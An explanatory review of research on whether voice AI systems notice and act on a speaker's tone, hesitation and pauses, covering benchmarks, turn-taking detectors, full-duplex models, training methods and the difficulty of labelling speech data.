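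The systems did much worse when the words suggested a specific wrong answer. Bartelds and colleagues had speakers with five different accents read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, then asked each system to name the accent. GPT Realtime 2 was right in at most one of 15 attempts for each speaker, while human listeners were right in 19 of 25 judgements. When an Australian voice read about Italy, GPT Realtime 2 called the accent Italian and described features of the voice that were not there. Older adults also read lines written for a young child. GPT Realtime 2 gave a child's age all 40 times, and Gemini gave an adult age in 19 of 40 attempts.

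*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) provides the broadest comparison, covering 28 systems, including nine commercial ones that hold live conversations. The four leading systems recognised cues in the sound of a call about as often as human volunteers did (0.77 against 0.79, after a correction for guessing). Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise their score for choosing the right action by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while perfect decisions about what they already hear would raise it by 0.28. The estimate is exploratory, but like the tests of small open models, it suggests that the main fault is in how systems act on what they hear.

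## Whether assistants act on what they hear

A voice assistant's ability to identify a hesitant tone when asked about it doesn't help a traveller if the assistant books the night flight anyway. *Hear2Act*, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues published in August 2026, measures whether a user's tone changes what an assistant does and whether the user ends up with the right option.

### Three unstated needs and eleven options

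Each of the 480 scenarios begins with a request, such as one for a cheap flight. The user also has three needs that the request leaves out: a firm requirement (a nonstop flight), a strong preference (a short journey) and a moderate one (travel by day). The assistant has a list of eleven options. Eight of them cover every combination of needs met and missed, with one option for each. A ninth meets all three needs but is worse in some other way, and the last two conflict with the original request. The assistant succeeds only if the dialogue ends on the single best option, so a random choice would succeed about 9% of the time.

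The assistant has up to 20 turns, and on each it may ask a question, recommend one option or confirm the current one. A simulated user answers by fixed rules. If the assistant asks about overnight travel, the user reveals the preference for flying by day. If it asks an open question, such as whether anything else matters, the user reveals only the most important need that the current option fails to meet, so one general question can't uncover everything.

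The user always objects in words to an option that breaks the firm requirement. The two preferences each come in two matched versions. In one, the user says that the night flight could work but adds that they prefer to travel during the day. In the other, the user says only "That could work...", and a speech synthesiser makes it sound hesitant.

### One request, two endings

Two dialogues about home security, both conducted by the text model Kimi K2.5, show how a search can go wrong or right. The user rents out a property on Airbnb and wants to monitor guests while respecting their privacy. The user also needs instant alerts, control from a phone and easy installation, but doesn't say so.

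In the first dialogue, Kimi has only the transcript. It recommends a system that sends delayed reports, and the user objects that they need to know about problems immediately. Kimi then recommends RapidResponse Mobile, which sends instant alerts to a phone but isn't easy to install. The user answers, "Okay, sounds good." Under the simulator's rules, this is a flat, unconvinced acceptance, but the transcript doesn't show this, and Kimi confirms the wrong option.

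In the second dialogue, Kimi also receives a label showing how the user feels about the current option. When the user objects to delayed reports, the label is "frustrated". Kimi now asks whether instant alerts would justify a higher price or a more complex setup, and the user repeats that instant notification is what matters. Kimi recommends RentalGuard Complete, which has instant alerts and phone control, and which owners can install themselves with video guides. The user says it sounds perfect, the label is "satisfied", and Kimi confirms the best option.

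The pair of dialogues illustrates the procedure better than the value of tone, because they diverge just after the user objects in words, before anyone says "Okay, sounds good". The user never mentions installation in either dialogue, so Kimi found the right system partly by luck or by a good guess about what owners want.

### Hearing the doubt without using it

Liu and colleagues first checked whether listeners could hear the doubt. Two annotators listened to 100 clips and judged whether the user regarded the recommendation as settled. They averaged 92% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-Omni, the study's main audio model, reached 85%. The clips came from the benchmark's own dialogues, where some users reject an option outright, so some answers may have been clear from the words alone. With a second speech synthesiser, people again scored 92%, but the model dropped to 76% and recognised only 64% of the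 unsettled replies.

The table shows how often the assistants reached the best option, averaged over Qwen2.5-Omni and the older Qwen2-Audio.

| What the assistant received | Preferences stated in words | Preferences signalled by voice |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 52.3% | 14.3% |
| Recording | 51.7% | 15.9% |
| Transcript and recording | 49.8% | 15.1% |
| Transcript and an emotion label from SpeechBrain | 49.0% | 29.0% |
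| Transcript and an emotion label from HuBERT | 50.8% | 32.5% |
| Transcript and the model's own written inference | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| Transcript and the true state | 50.0% | 40.5% |

When the words no longer expressed the preferences, assistants given only the transcript scored 38 percentage points lower. Adding the recording raised their scores by less than one point, even though Qwen2.5-Omni could usually tell a settled reply from an unsettled one.

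A two-step method recovered much more of the lost performance. The model first listened to the user's reply and wrote one short sentence about whether the recommendation seemed settled. It then chose its next action from the transcript and that sentence, without the recording. Success rose to 39.6%, almost as high as when the model received the true state.

Even when given the user's true state, the assistants were wrong in about six dialogues out of ten, so mishearing the user doesn't explain all their errors. The simulator's rules imply that the user sounds satisfied with any option that meets all three needs. If so, an assistant could recommend options one by one until the user sounded satisfied. It would need at most eleven recommendations and would stop at either the best option or the one runner-up that also meets all three needs. If it went through the list in random order, it would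 stop at the best option half the time.

### What a correct label is worth

Stronger models made better use of the same information. Liu and colleagues gave five text models either the transcript alone or the transcript with the true state after each turn. When only the user's voice signalled their preferences, adding the true state raised average success from 26.9% to 63.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 50.3% to 79.8%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 13.2% to 56.2%. When the user stated their preferences, adding the true state raised the average only from 66.4% to 72.7%.

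The labels mainly stopped the models from settling too early. Without them, the assistant stopped the search on an inferior option in 69.7% of dialogues, compared with 26.7% with them. With the labels, questions per dialogue rose from 1.8 to 4.3. All three needs emerged in only 30% of dialogues, less than half the success rate, so the models often reached the best option without hearing every need, as Kimi did.

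Would any label have had this effect? In a further test on 48 scenarios, the researchers gave the same five models false labels.

| Label after each turn | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.8% |
| Always "resolved" | 35.4% |
| Labels shuffled between turns | 42.5% |
| Always "unresolved" | 53.3% |
| Correct | 68.1% |

Accurate labels beat a constant "unresolved" label by about 15 points. But the constant label produced 18.5 of the 33.3 points gained, even though it carries no information about the user's voice. An assistant that always treated the user as having an unmet need would therefore do fairly well on this benchmark without using the voice at all. Its long dialogues would be tiresome for users, but the success rate doesn't penalise length.

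### The question inside the two-step method

The result for the audio models is harder to interpret because the instructions differed between the two methods. In the first step of the two-step method, the model had to judge whether the user's vocal delivery suggested that the recommendation was settled. When the models received the transcript and recording together, they were told not to confirm an option that might still be unresolved, but the instructions didn't mention the voice. The two-step method therefore specifies what to listen for and also puts the answer in writing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

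They also lacked a control in which the model answers the same question from the transcript. If a model that couldn't hear the user often wrote "unresolved", it would gain some of the benefit of the constant label, and that part of the improvement would not come from the voice.

Adding emotion labels from separate classifiers to the prompt roughly doubled success, even though the assistant did not have to answer a question about the voice. This is evidence that the question does not explain everything. But even a general emotion label gives the assistant a hint that the user's feelings matter.

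A reminder alone can make a model much more likely to act on what it hears. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *ParaBridge*, tested Qwen3-Omni on requests that call for a different reply depending on who is speaking, how they sound or what is audible in the background. For example, a child's voice asks about using a kitchen knife. The model took such cues into account 14.6% of the time. With a reminder in the prompt to attend to the voice as well as the words and respond appropriately, the figure rose to 29.0%. The reminder was the same for every recording, so it contained no information about how any particular voice sounded.

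Asking a model to describe how a caller sounds is not enough to make it act on what it hears. In one of Mangla's experiments, Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote a sentence about how a caller sounded before choosing an action. This raised its score by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was within the margin of error. The descriptions were often too mild. For example, the model described a sobbing caller as "stressed and weary". In 22 of the 30 cases where the description understated or misjudged the caller's state, the model had identified that state correctly in a multiple-choice question.

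Mangla also tested whether adding information to the prompt helped Gemini handle emotional calls. When the instructions gave no rule for the caller's state, Gemini chose correctly 40% of the time. This rose to 57% with a rule of the form "normally do this, but if the caller sounds distressed, do that", and to 83% with both the rule and an accurate description of the voice.

These results suggest why the two-step method did so well in *Hear2Act*. The first step produces a written answer to whether the recommendation is resolved, and the model is instructed not to confirm an unresolved one in the second step, so it can apply that rule directly to the answer. With a freer description, such as "the user sounds a little tired", the model would still have to work out whether to keep searching. A developer can copy this method only if they know in advance which question matters for the task.

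*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* describes a more exact way to locate the failure, using three tests for each item. A model must name the speaker's state, choose the better reply when given that state in writing, and choose the better reply from the recording alone. A model that passes the first two tests and fails the third has both skills but does not combine them. Liu and colleagues measured something similar, but they report averages over different sets of clips and dialogues, so their results don't show whether a model that got a dialogue wrong had misheard the user in it.

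### A narrower world than real conversation

Hesitation is easier to interpret in the simulated users than in real ones, because the simulator chooses how each reply is delivered based on whether the user has an unmet need. Satisfied users sound warm, enthusiastic or relieved, and reluctant ones sound hesitant, lukewarm or flat. None of them pauses to check a calendar, searches for a word in a second language or says "um" out of habit. An assistant that treated every hesitation as a sign of an unmet need would be right in these dialogues, but it would needlessly bother many real users.

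The figures of 14.3% and 15.1% are also weak evidence of how much a leading voice model of late 2026 would gain from the recording. The two audio models are open models from 2024 and 2025 with about 7 billion parameters each, and the study's strong text models received no audio.

### Panic gets through more easily than resignation

But commercial systems show a similar gap. Bartelds and colleagues put their four systems in charge of simulated calls. Three of the four could recognise the caller's tone when asked. As emergency dispatchers, each system ended the call in all five of its runs when a crying caller insisted nothing was wrong. As bank officers, the systems approved a transfer of $8,400 in 19 of 20 runs, although the customer sounded frightened. As recruiters, they signed up a sarcastic volunteer every time.

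The researchers then told the systems to notice how callers sounded and not to rely on the words alone if the voice signalled distress, coercion or insincerity. The systems then escalated the frightened customer's transfer in 15 of 20 runs. But they still closed the call on the crying caller in 19 of 20, even though they mentioned the distress more often. With a milder instruction to pay attention to the voice, GPT Realtime 2 escalated three of five frightened transfers and three of five calm ones, so it escalated more often but was no better at telling the two apart.

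Mangla's benchmark, VoxParity, tests this kind of decision on a larger scale, with 183 scenarios. Each system hears a recording and, separately, reads its exact transcript. Mangla measures how much the recording improves the system's actions and compares that improvement with the change for a pipeline that never hears the recording. Of the 23 systems that could take this test, 11 improved significantly more than the pipeline. Those 11 included only one of the seven live voice agents and neither of OpenAI's two systems.

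The kind of feeling made a large difference. After recognising panic, grief or another acute alarm, the four leading systems still did what the words suggested in 6% of cases. After recognising a quieter state, such as confusion, resignation or sarcasm, they did so in 52%. The difference was smaller for human volunteers, at 7% and 26%, but their figures include cases where they may have missed the cue. Counted the same way on the same calls, the leading systems' figures were 19% and 57%.

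Mangla chose the two groups after looking at the results, so the contrast needs a new test. If it holds, it is bad for hesitant users, because a doubtful "That could work..." sounds much more like resignation than panic.

### Same words, different reply

In much conversation, the assistant has no task to complete and only has to reply fittingly. *ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with sentences that people might say in two contrasting ways. For example, one speaker sounds happy when saying that the city is planning a new mall near their house, and another sounds angry when saying the same thing. The first should get a cheerful reply and the second a sympathetic one. *ParaS2S* scored each reply from 1 to 5 on how well its content and tone suited the speaker.

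A pipeline that read only the transcript scored 3.18. GPT-4o's audio model scored 3.40, Gemini 3.55 and Qwen2.5-Omni 3.37, so hearing the speaker added little. An average near 3 can be misleading, because a model that replies cheerfully about the mall both times may score 5 for one reply and 1 for the other, which makes it look moderately good at both.

Yang and colleagues also found that a model that graded the replies by listening could make the same mistake as the models it graded, inferring the speaker's mood from the words. They got better results by having separate programs write down the words and the tone, then giving these notes to a text model to grade. When the text model was given the user's true style, its scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human scores, compared with 0.62 for the listening model. When the programs had to infer the user's style too, the correlation was 0.72.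 Putting the tone into words therefore seems to help with judging replies as well as choosing actions.

*WavBench* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to grade five spoken dialogue models. In its implicit dialogues, the user never mentions the feeling that the model should respond to. For example, a user might say "My life is a mess" in an exhausted voice, and a good reply would be comforting in both words and tone. Gemini graded the transcript and the sound of each reply separately, on a ten-point scale.

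| | Wording, one turn | Wording, four turns | Voice, one turn | Voice, four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.85 | 4.88 | 3.17 | 1.25 |
| Kimi-Audio | 1.84 | 4.57 | 3.21 | 1.08 |
| MiMo-Audio | 2.23 | 4.61 | 2.47 | 1.04 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 1.12 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 1.21 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 2.43 | 4.48 | 2.96 | 1.23 |

Every model scored higher for wording and lower for voice in four-turn dialogues than in single exchanges. Li and colleagues conclude that earlier turns help a model say something relevant, but that it becomes harder for the model to match its vocal style to the user's changing mood. That is plausible, since a longer transcript contains more evidence about what the user needs. An overall average would not have shown this pattern, because all five models score between 2.55 and 2.78.

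The scores look odd. Under the grading instructions, a reply that scores 2 for wording is not fluent and contains grammatical errors, which hardly describes GPT-4o's replies. The lowest possible score for voice is 1, so nearly every reply in the longer dialogues must have received the minimum. Yet GPT-4o produced the right emotion 95.5% of the time when the user asked for one. It may have failed to infer which emotion was needed, or the grading may have worked badly on these dialogues. The difference between wording and voice is worth investigating, but the table is weak evidence of its size.

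### Training the response to tone

Models can learn to adapt their replies. Yang and colleagues first trained Kimi-Audio on examples of suitable replies, which raised its score from 2.35 to 3.96. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produced several replies to each recording, a second model scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. This raised the score to 4.38. The scoring model had learned from a version of the benchmark's own judge, so some of the improvement could come from matching how that judge scores, although Yang and colleagues report that human raters also preferred the result. With reinforcement learning, 20 hours of example conversations gave better results than 100 hours of examples alone.

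Wang and colleagues' model already behaved better when the prompt reminded it to listen, so they could train it to behave that way without the reminder and without examples of good replies. In their method, the model replies to a recording with no reminder in the prompt. At each token of the reply, the software compares the model's probabilities for the next token with those it would give if the prompt had included the reminder. Training reduces the difference between the two.

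After training on 1,000 examples, the model took the relevant cue into account 40.3% of the time without a reminder, compared with 29.0% with a reminder before training. All the examples involved a child speaking or a child audible in the background, but the model's score on emotional voices also rose, from 0% to 55.6%. These gains were not simply the result of more caution, because the model reacted needlessly only 3.4% of the time when the same request came in a voice that gave no cause for concern, compared with 6.1% for the untrained model with the reminder.

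The training barely changed the model's internal states before the last two of its 48 layers. This fits the earlier evidence that models often represent a tone without giving it enough weight in the answer. In dialogues where the trained model had to remember the cue until the third turn, however, it took the cue into account only 7.9% of the time, compared with 4.1% for the untrained model with the reminder. Those dialogues tested only cues about children, so nobody yet knows how long a traveller's hesitation would keep affecting the assistant's choices.

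## How voice systems interpret silence

Before an assistant can act on a hesitant reply, it has to decide whether the reply is over. In the flight example, the traveller says "That could work..." and trails off. If the assistant speaks at once, it may cut off "...if there's nothing earlier", but if it waits too long, the traveller may wonder whether the connection has dropped.

### Timing the silence

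A turn-based system usually uses a voice activity detector, a small program that labels incoming sound as speech or non-speech, to decide whether a silence ends the user's turn. OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, a guide for developers, describes the default method. When speech stops, the detector starts timing the silence. If the user speaks again before a fixed limit, which is 500 milliseconds in the guide's sample settings, the turn continues. Otherwise the detector ends the turn, and only then does the language model start on a reply.

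Suppose a caller says "I'd like to fly on", stops for a second to look at a calendar, and then adds "Thursday morning". A system that ends the turn after 500 milliseconds of silence answers a request that has no date. Raising the limit to 1.5 seconds lets the system receive the whole request, but it then waits 1.5 seconds after every finished turn, even a plain "yes". Over 20 caller turns, that adds up to 30 seconds of waiting, compared with 10 seconds at the shorter limit, and the model still needs time to compose each reply. Even the shorter limit is longer than the gap people usually leave between turns in conversation.

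A limit in between doesn't solve the problem. The median pause in the material for *People Making Conversation* (2026), a test of how naturally voice systems converse, was 0.97 seconds, so a limit of about one second would still cause interruptions during nearly half of the pauses. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) describe the same trade-off at OpenAI, where a detector that triggers too soon cuts the user off and one that triggers too late makes the assistant feel sluggish.

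OpenAI also offers a "semantic" detector, which estimates how likely the user is to have finished and adjusts the limit. It waits longer after speech that trails off in "ummm" than after a definite statement. This should help the caller with the calendar, although OpenAI warns that replies may be slower.

Detectors can also shorten the silence before a user speaks. In the sample settings, each turn's audio begins 300 milliseconds before the detected speech. If the model receives only that audio, a one-second delay before "That could work..." shrinks to 300 milliseconds. But the application gets a notification when speech starts, so a developer could measure the delay and pass it to the model.

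### Finished, thinking or reluctant

A traveller may fall silent after saying "That could work" for at least three reasons. They may have finished speaking and be happy for the assistant to book the flight, they may still be thinking, or they may be reluctant and hope the assistant will ask what is wrong. The assistant should book the flight in the first case, wait in the second and ask a question in the third.

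An end-of-turn detector only estimates whether the user has finished speaking. A perfect one would identify a silent traveller who is still thinking, but it could not distinguish a contented traveller from a reluctant one. If these three explanations for the silence are equally likely, the initial uncertainty is 1.58 bits. Perfect detection removes 0.92 bits and leaves 0.67. An assistant that relied on it alone would choose the right action at most two-thirds of the time.

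### A decision every 80 milliseconds

A full-duplex model can make these decisions itself, without a separate detector. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) describe one such system in *An LLM Is All You Need*. Their company, AveraLabs, built it by adapting Qwen3-Omni, which normally talks in turns. The system divides time into 80-millisecond frames. In each frame, it takes in the user's latest audio and its own previous token, then produces one new token, which is either a piece of a word or a timing mark.

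Under fixed rules, a silent system can only stay silent or start speaking. While it is speaking, it can continue with the next piece of a word, pause briefly or yield the floor. To backchannel, it starts speaking, says "mhm" and yields again while the user is still talking. If the user interrupts, the system receives the new sound in the next few frames and can yield instead of continuing its sentence.

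During a one-second pause, the system decides whether to speak once per frame, or about 12 times. If those decisions were independent, a 3% chance of speaking in each frame would make it interrupt 31% of one-second pauses. To stay silent through 99% of them, it would need a chance below 0.1% per frame, but to answer 90% of finished turns within half a second, it would need a chance of about 32%. The silence may sound the same whether the user is pausing or has finished, so the system has to tell the two apart by what the user said beforehand and how they said it.

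Full-duplex models have no fixed limit for pauses, but the calculation suggests that they still have to guess whether the user has finished, and they do so many times a second. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article about OpenAI's GPT-Live, argues instead that full-duplex operation makes this guessing redundant because the model decides from moment to moment.

A voice model's training may teach it little about why people pause. In *CharDuplex*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built training conversations by marking places in written dialogues where the user stops to think, then inserting silence there in the audio. The user always has more to say after these gaps, and the model learns to stay quiet during them. A later stage of training included a reward for prompt replies, which was highest for an immediate answer and fell to zero after two seconds.

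### What OpenAI has shown about GPT-Live

GPT-Live is the most widely deployed test of this approach. Unlike OpenAI's cascaded and turn-based systems, it doesn't need a detector to decide that the user's turn has ended before the main model can start work. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said that when a user takes a moment to think, ChatGPT Voice "now waits instead of jumping in and interrupting".

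OpenAI gave no figure at launch for how well GPT-Live handles pauses. It reported that people preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. GPT-Live-1 also scored 84.2% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 45.3% for its predecessor, but it had help from a separate reasoning model. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* points out that OpenAI compared GPT-Live only with its own older system and did not disclose its latency, architecture or training data. The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) cover safety, not the handling of pauses.

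OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (September 2026) reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher on Full-Duplex-Bench than GPT-Realtime-2.1, an earlier OpenAI voice model. The benchmark covers turn-taking, interruptions and backchannels as well as pauses, so the score doesn't only measure how well a model waits through pauses. Speak, a company that makes a language tutor, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems. Learners often pause to find a word, so this suggests that GPT-Live-1 waits better, although OpenAI doesn't report how many conversations Speak compared.

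GPT-Live's backchannels, small reactions such as "mm-hm," are weak evidence that it understands the user, because developers can control how often it makes them. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* explains how to set the frequency in the prompt, from none to very frequent. A sample prompt for an encouraging coach sets a target of eight to twelve in half a minute. A hesitant user who hears "mm-hm" therefore can't conclude that the assistant has noticed the hesitation.

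### What reaches the second model

In ChatGPT, GPT-Live delegates harder work to another model. OpenAI has not disclosed whether that model receives any information about the user's voice. OpenAI's developer documentation partly answers this question for systems that developers build themselves.

In client delegation, one of two arrangements developers can choose, the developer's application runs the second model. OpenAI sends the application fragments of transcript with start and end times. A separate message signals that GPT-Live is delegating a task, but it contains neither the user's words nor a description of the task. Pipecat, a toolkit for building voice agents, sends the transcript since the last handover to the second model, which has to infer the request. The times may show a silence, but tone of voice is lost unless something else describes it.

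In the other arrangement, GPT-Live sends what OpenAI calls "conversation context" to a second model that OpenAI hosts. The documentation doesn't specify whether this context includes sound or notes about delivery. It is unlikely to include sound, because OpenAI calls the second model a "backend text model" in its announcement.

The voice model may therefore be the only part of the system that can detect a hesitation, and it would have to respond before handing over the task. OpenAI's sample prompt for a booking assistant tells GPT-Live to hand over when the user wants to create a booking, but to ask first if the user's intent is unclear. "That could work..." could fall under either rule. If the voice model treats it as a request to book, the second model may receive just those three words, which look like consent.

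### Acting at the right moment and following through

*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 voice models, not including GPT-Live, on eight actions: waiting, ignoring irrelevant speech, taking a turn, backchannelling, stopping, holding the floor, recovering from an interruption and interrupting. It divided these into 24 conditions. Waiting, for example, covers pauses within a sentence, pauses between sentences and unbroken speech. Of the 4,691 test items, 2,531 came from recordings of real conversations and the rest from synthetic speech.

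Each action gets two scores. The first measures whether the model did the right thing at the right moment, and the second measures whether its later behaviour fitted that action. After waiting, the model must give a relevant reply that uses some of what the user went on to say. After a backchannel, its next remark must be consistent with the understanding it showed. The second score counts only cases where the model passed the first.

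The table gives both scores for waiting but only the first for backchannels. To pass, a backchannel had to be short and express agreement or uncertainty, whichever the situation required.

| Model | Stayed silent | Then used what the user added | Suitable backchannel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 99.8% | 95.7% | 0.2% |
| Grok Voice | 99.2% | 74.3% | 0.8% |
| Lychee-FD | 98.2% | 53.1% | 2.2% |
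| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 98.0% | 85.4% | 1.0% |
| Voila-Autonomous | 96.2% | 45.8% | 1.5% |
| FLM-Audio | 95.5% | 18.3% | 0.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 95.2% | 74.4% | 2.5% |
| BayLing-Duplex | 92.8% | 31.2% | 0.2% |
| VITA-1.5 | 91.8% | 64.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 89.3% | 90.5% | 3.8% |
| Moshi | 82.2% | 45.6% | 6.2% |
| Freeze-Omni | 73.2% | 23.2% | 0.2% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 51.7% | 70.3% | 31.0% |
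| Mini-Omni2 | 8.7% | 32.7% | 0.0% |

Most models waited well, but several then gave replies that ignored what the user had added. FLM-Audio stayed silent 95.5% of the time but used the new information in fewer than one in five of those cases. Hardly any model produced suitable backchannels. The exception was Raon-SpeechChat, whose developers had trained it with a special backchannel token, but it was one of the worst at waiting.

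The models could have earned their high waiting scores just by being slow. The pauses lasted between 0.2 and 1 second, and the model only had to stay silent until the pause ended, so a system that always took more than a second to reply would pass without making any judgement about the user. The closed models Gemini, GPT-Realtime and Grok were slow even when the user's request was predictable and the ideal reply was immediate, starting within half a second in at most 0.5% of cases.

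### Patience and speed

Full-Duplex-Bench, an older test, measures how often a system takes the turn when the user has only paused and when the user has finished. Chen and colleagues ran their system on it in November 2026 and took the other results from the benchmark's published table. Their comparison did not include SteerablePlex, so its row comes from *SteerablePlex* (2026).

| System | Took the turn in synthetic pauses | Took it in recorded pauses | Took it when the user had finished | Delay before replying |
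|---|---|---|---|---|
| AveraLabs | 17.0% | 26.7% | 99.7% | 0.44 s |
| SteerablePlex | 39.4% | 50.0% | 100% | 0.16 s |
| PersonaPlex | 58.4% | 66.2% | 99.2% | 0.07 s |
| Freeze-Omni | 64.2% | 48.1% | 33.6% | 0.95 s |
| dGSLM | 93.4% | 93.5% | 97.5% | 0.35 s |
| Moshi | 98.5% | 98.0% | 94.1% | 0.27 s |
| Gemini Live 2.0 | 25.5% | 31.0% | 65.5% | 1.30 s |
| GPT-Realtime | 1.0% | 12.0% | 100% | 1.47 s |

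In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the AveraLabs system started speaking during 17.0% of the synthetic pauses, compared with 58.4% for PersonaPlex, the next-best open system. The gap is large, though there were only 137 synthetic pauses. The AveraLabs system also replied nearly every time the user had finished, so it didn't avoid interrupting just by rarely speaking. Freeze-Omni, by contrast, stayed silent after about two-thirds of finished turns. GPT-Realtime interrupted least but took almost 1.5 seconds to reply.

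How often Moshi appears to wait depends heavily on how waiting is defined. It took the turn in 98% of pauses on Full-Duplex-Bench. *DuplexAct* counted it as waiting 82% of the time, but allowed it to start talking as soon as the pause ended.

Newer tests of the commercial systems show the same trade-off between waiting through pauses and replying quickly. *IndicFDB* (2026) compared four of them across several Indian languages and English. Each pause score is the share of pauses that a system handled correctly, and the ranges cover the languages tested.

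| System | Pauses handled correctly | Average delay before replying |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live | 24–74% | 0.07–0.28 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 100% | 1.13–1.40 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | at least 99% | 1.75–2.20 s |
| Grok Voice | at least 99% | 2.46–2.56 s |

GPT-Live replied faster than the human speakers used for comparison in nine of ten languages, but often took over when the user paused. This is evidence against OpenAI's promise that GPT-Live waits, at least in those languages. OpenAI acknowledges that it optimised GPT-Live for some of the most popular languages, so the system may interrupt English speakers less than the lowest scores suggest. The result is compatible with GPT-Live's large gain on Full-Duplex-Bench, since better turn-taking can raise a system's total score even if it still interrupts people who are thinking.

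In *People Making Conversation*, GPT Realtime typically spoke 0.5 seconds after a finished turn, but 1.0 to 1.1 seconds after a mid-turn pause began. It seems to have used some clue that the user hadn't finished, but this longer wait was only slightly longer than the median pause.

### Waiting without understanding

A system can wait through a hesitation without understanding it. For example, it could stay silent for a second after the traveller's voice trails off, then book the night flight anyway. In *DuplexAct*'s waiting tests, the user always has more to say after a pause, so staying silent is always correct. The tests include no pauses from someone who has finished speaking and hopes the assistant will ask what is wrong.

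Two other conditions in *DuplexAct* come closer to testing whether a model understands hesitation. In one, the model is explaining something technical and the user says an uncertain "Hmm?" The model should keep talking but simplify the explanation. The four closed models kept talking 89 to 96% of the time, but simplified the explanation in only 2 to 15% of those cases. Some models write their replies faster than they speak them, so they may have already written the rest of the explanation when the user says "Hmm?" and be unable to change it, even if they recognise the doubt.

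In the other condition, the model should respond to hesitation by interrupting rather than waiting. For example, when a user struggles aloud to choose between several travel recommendations, the model should offer a suggestion. Across 200 such items, GPT-Realtime interrupted in 23 and gave useful help in three. Gemini interrupted in seven and helped in one, while Qwen interrupted in eight and helped in six. Grok never interrupted. Moshi interrupted in 178 and helped in none, so its frequent interruptions were no better a sign of understanding than Grok's silence. These results show that a system can score almost perfectly on waiting and still rarely help when a hesitating user needs it, though designers may reasonably prefer an assistant that doesn't interrupt.

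A system can also misunderstand the sounds people make while listening. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) tested GPT-Live and agents built with two similar toolkits, Pipecat and LiveKit. While the agent was speaking, the other party sometimes said "ajá", roughly "uh-huh", to show they were listening. The Pipecat agent treated this as an answer to its offer ten times, and GPT-Live did so once. In 3 of 15 calls, the Pipecat agent recorded an agreement right after an "ajá". The LiveKit agent did this in two calls and GPT-Live in none. The study did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

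GPT-Live stopped speaking after 20 of 29 such sounds, but not necessarily in response to them. It also stopped in 13 of 29 comparison cases in which nobody had spoken, because it often pauses for about a second in the middle of its own replies.

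## What training data and benchmarks teach about delivery

Developers could correct a voice agent that mistakes "ajá" for consent if they had thousands of recordings labelled with what the speakers meant, but those labels are hard to get. Anyone can check a transcript against the recording and count the mistakes. The recording doesn't contain the speaker's intention, so developers have to ask people to infer it or tell actors what to convey.

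### Checking words and inferring meanings

Porupski, Dropuljić and Ljubešić (2026), in *Umm... With Transformers?*, studied about 3,900 hours of speeches from the Croatian, Czech, Polish and Serbian parliaments. One program marked filled pauses, such as "um", with an F1 of about 0.92. Another rated how positive each utterance was, and its ratings explained about 65% of the variation in human ratings. Both programs agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The two figures are on different scales, so they don't show how much harder it is to label attitude than an "um". Even a perfect sentiment rating wouldn't be enough to identify the speaker's intention, since a politician can praise a bill sarcastically.

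People also disagree about how a voice sounds. For *ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026), six people compared pairs of recordings for qualities such as emphasis, speaking rate and apparent age. Their agreement was 0.67 overall and 0.365 for age on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If the raters used the three possible answers equally often, two of them would have agreed on about 78% of pairs overall and 58% of pairs about age. These figures cover only the sound of the voice, and raters who agree that a speaker sounds slow may still disagree about why.

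The label for acted speech is the instruction the actor received, which may not match what listeners hear. *DEAF* found that people identified the intended emotion in synthetic voices only 52% of the time.

Developers can also have a language model choose the labels. *SpokenUS* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 52,390 spoken dialogues between customers and assistants, mostly made by having a speech synthesiser read out written dialogues. For most customer turns, a language model read the text and chose one of seven emotions, and the synthesiser used a matching tone. On 319 turns that people had already labelled, the model's choice matched theirs 75% of the time.

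In ordinary conversation, listeners use the voice to work out feelings that the words may not reveal. In this speech data, the feeling came from the written dialogue, so a careful reader could have guessed most of what the voice conveys. Training on such speech would do little to teach an assistant to use tone. The seven labels also leave out doubt and reluctance. The closest is "dissatisfied", which makes the synthesiser sound angry, contemptuous, disgusted or defiant, none of which fits a traveller who trails off after "That could work..."

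### Hesitation added by rule

Lee and colleagues wanted their customers to be disfluent as well as emotional. They first decided which utterances to alter, using a formula based on recorded customer-service conversations:

P(disfluent) = 1 − 0.9453ᴸ,

where L is the number of words. A three-word reply has a 16% chance of becoming disfluent, a ten-word one 43% and a twenty-word one 68%. The software then picks one of six types with equal probability, including filled pauses, repetitions and restarts. Corrections always replace a key detail, such as the day of a booking. The other types go within two words of a key detail half the time and at a random point in the utterance the other half.

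The rule has some basis in research, which has found that speakers are more disfluent around names and numbers. But it copies where people hesitate without copying why. It is just as likely to put an "uh" before "Tuesday" when the customer is certain of the day as when they are guessing. Once the words are known, the inserted "uh" adds no information about the customer's doubts, so I(M; D | W) is zero for this kind of hesitation. A model that learned from this data to ignore hesitation would misread real speakers, whose hesitation can signal doubt.

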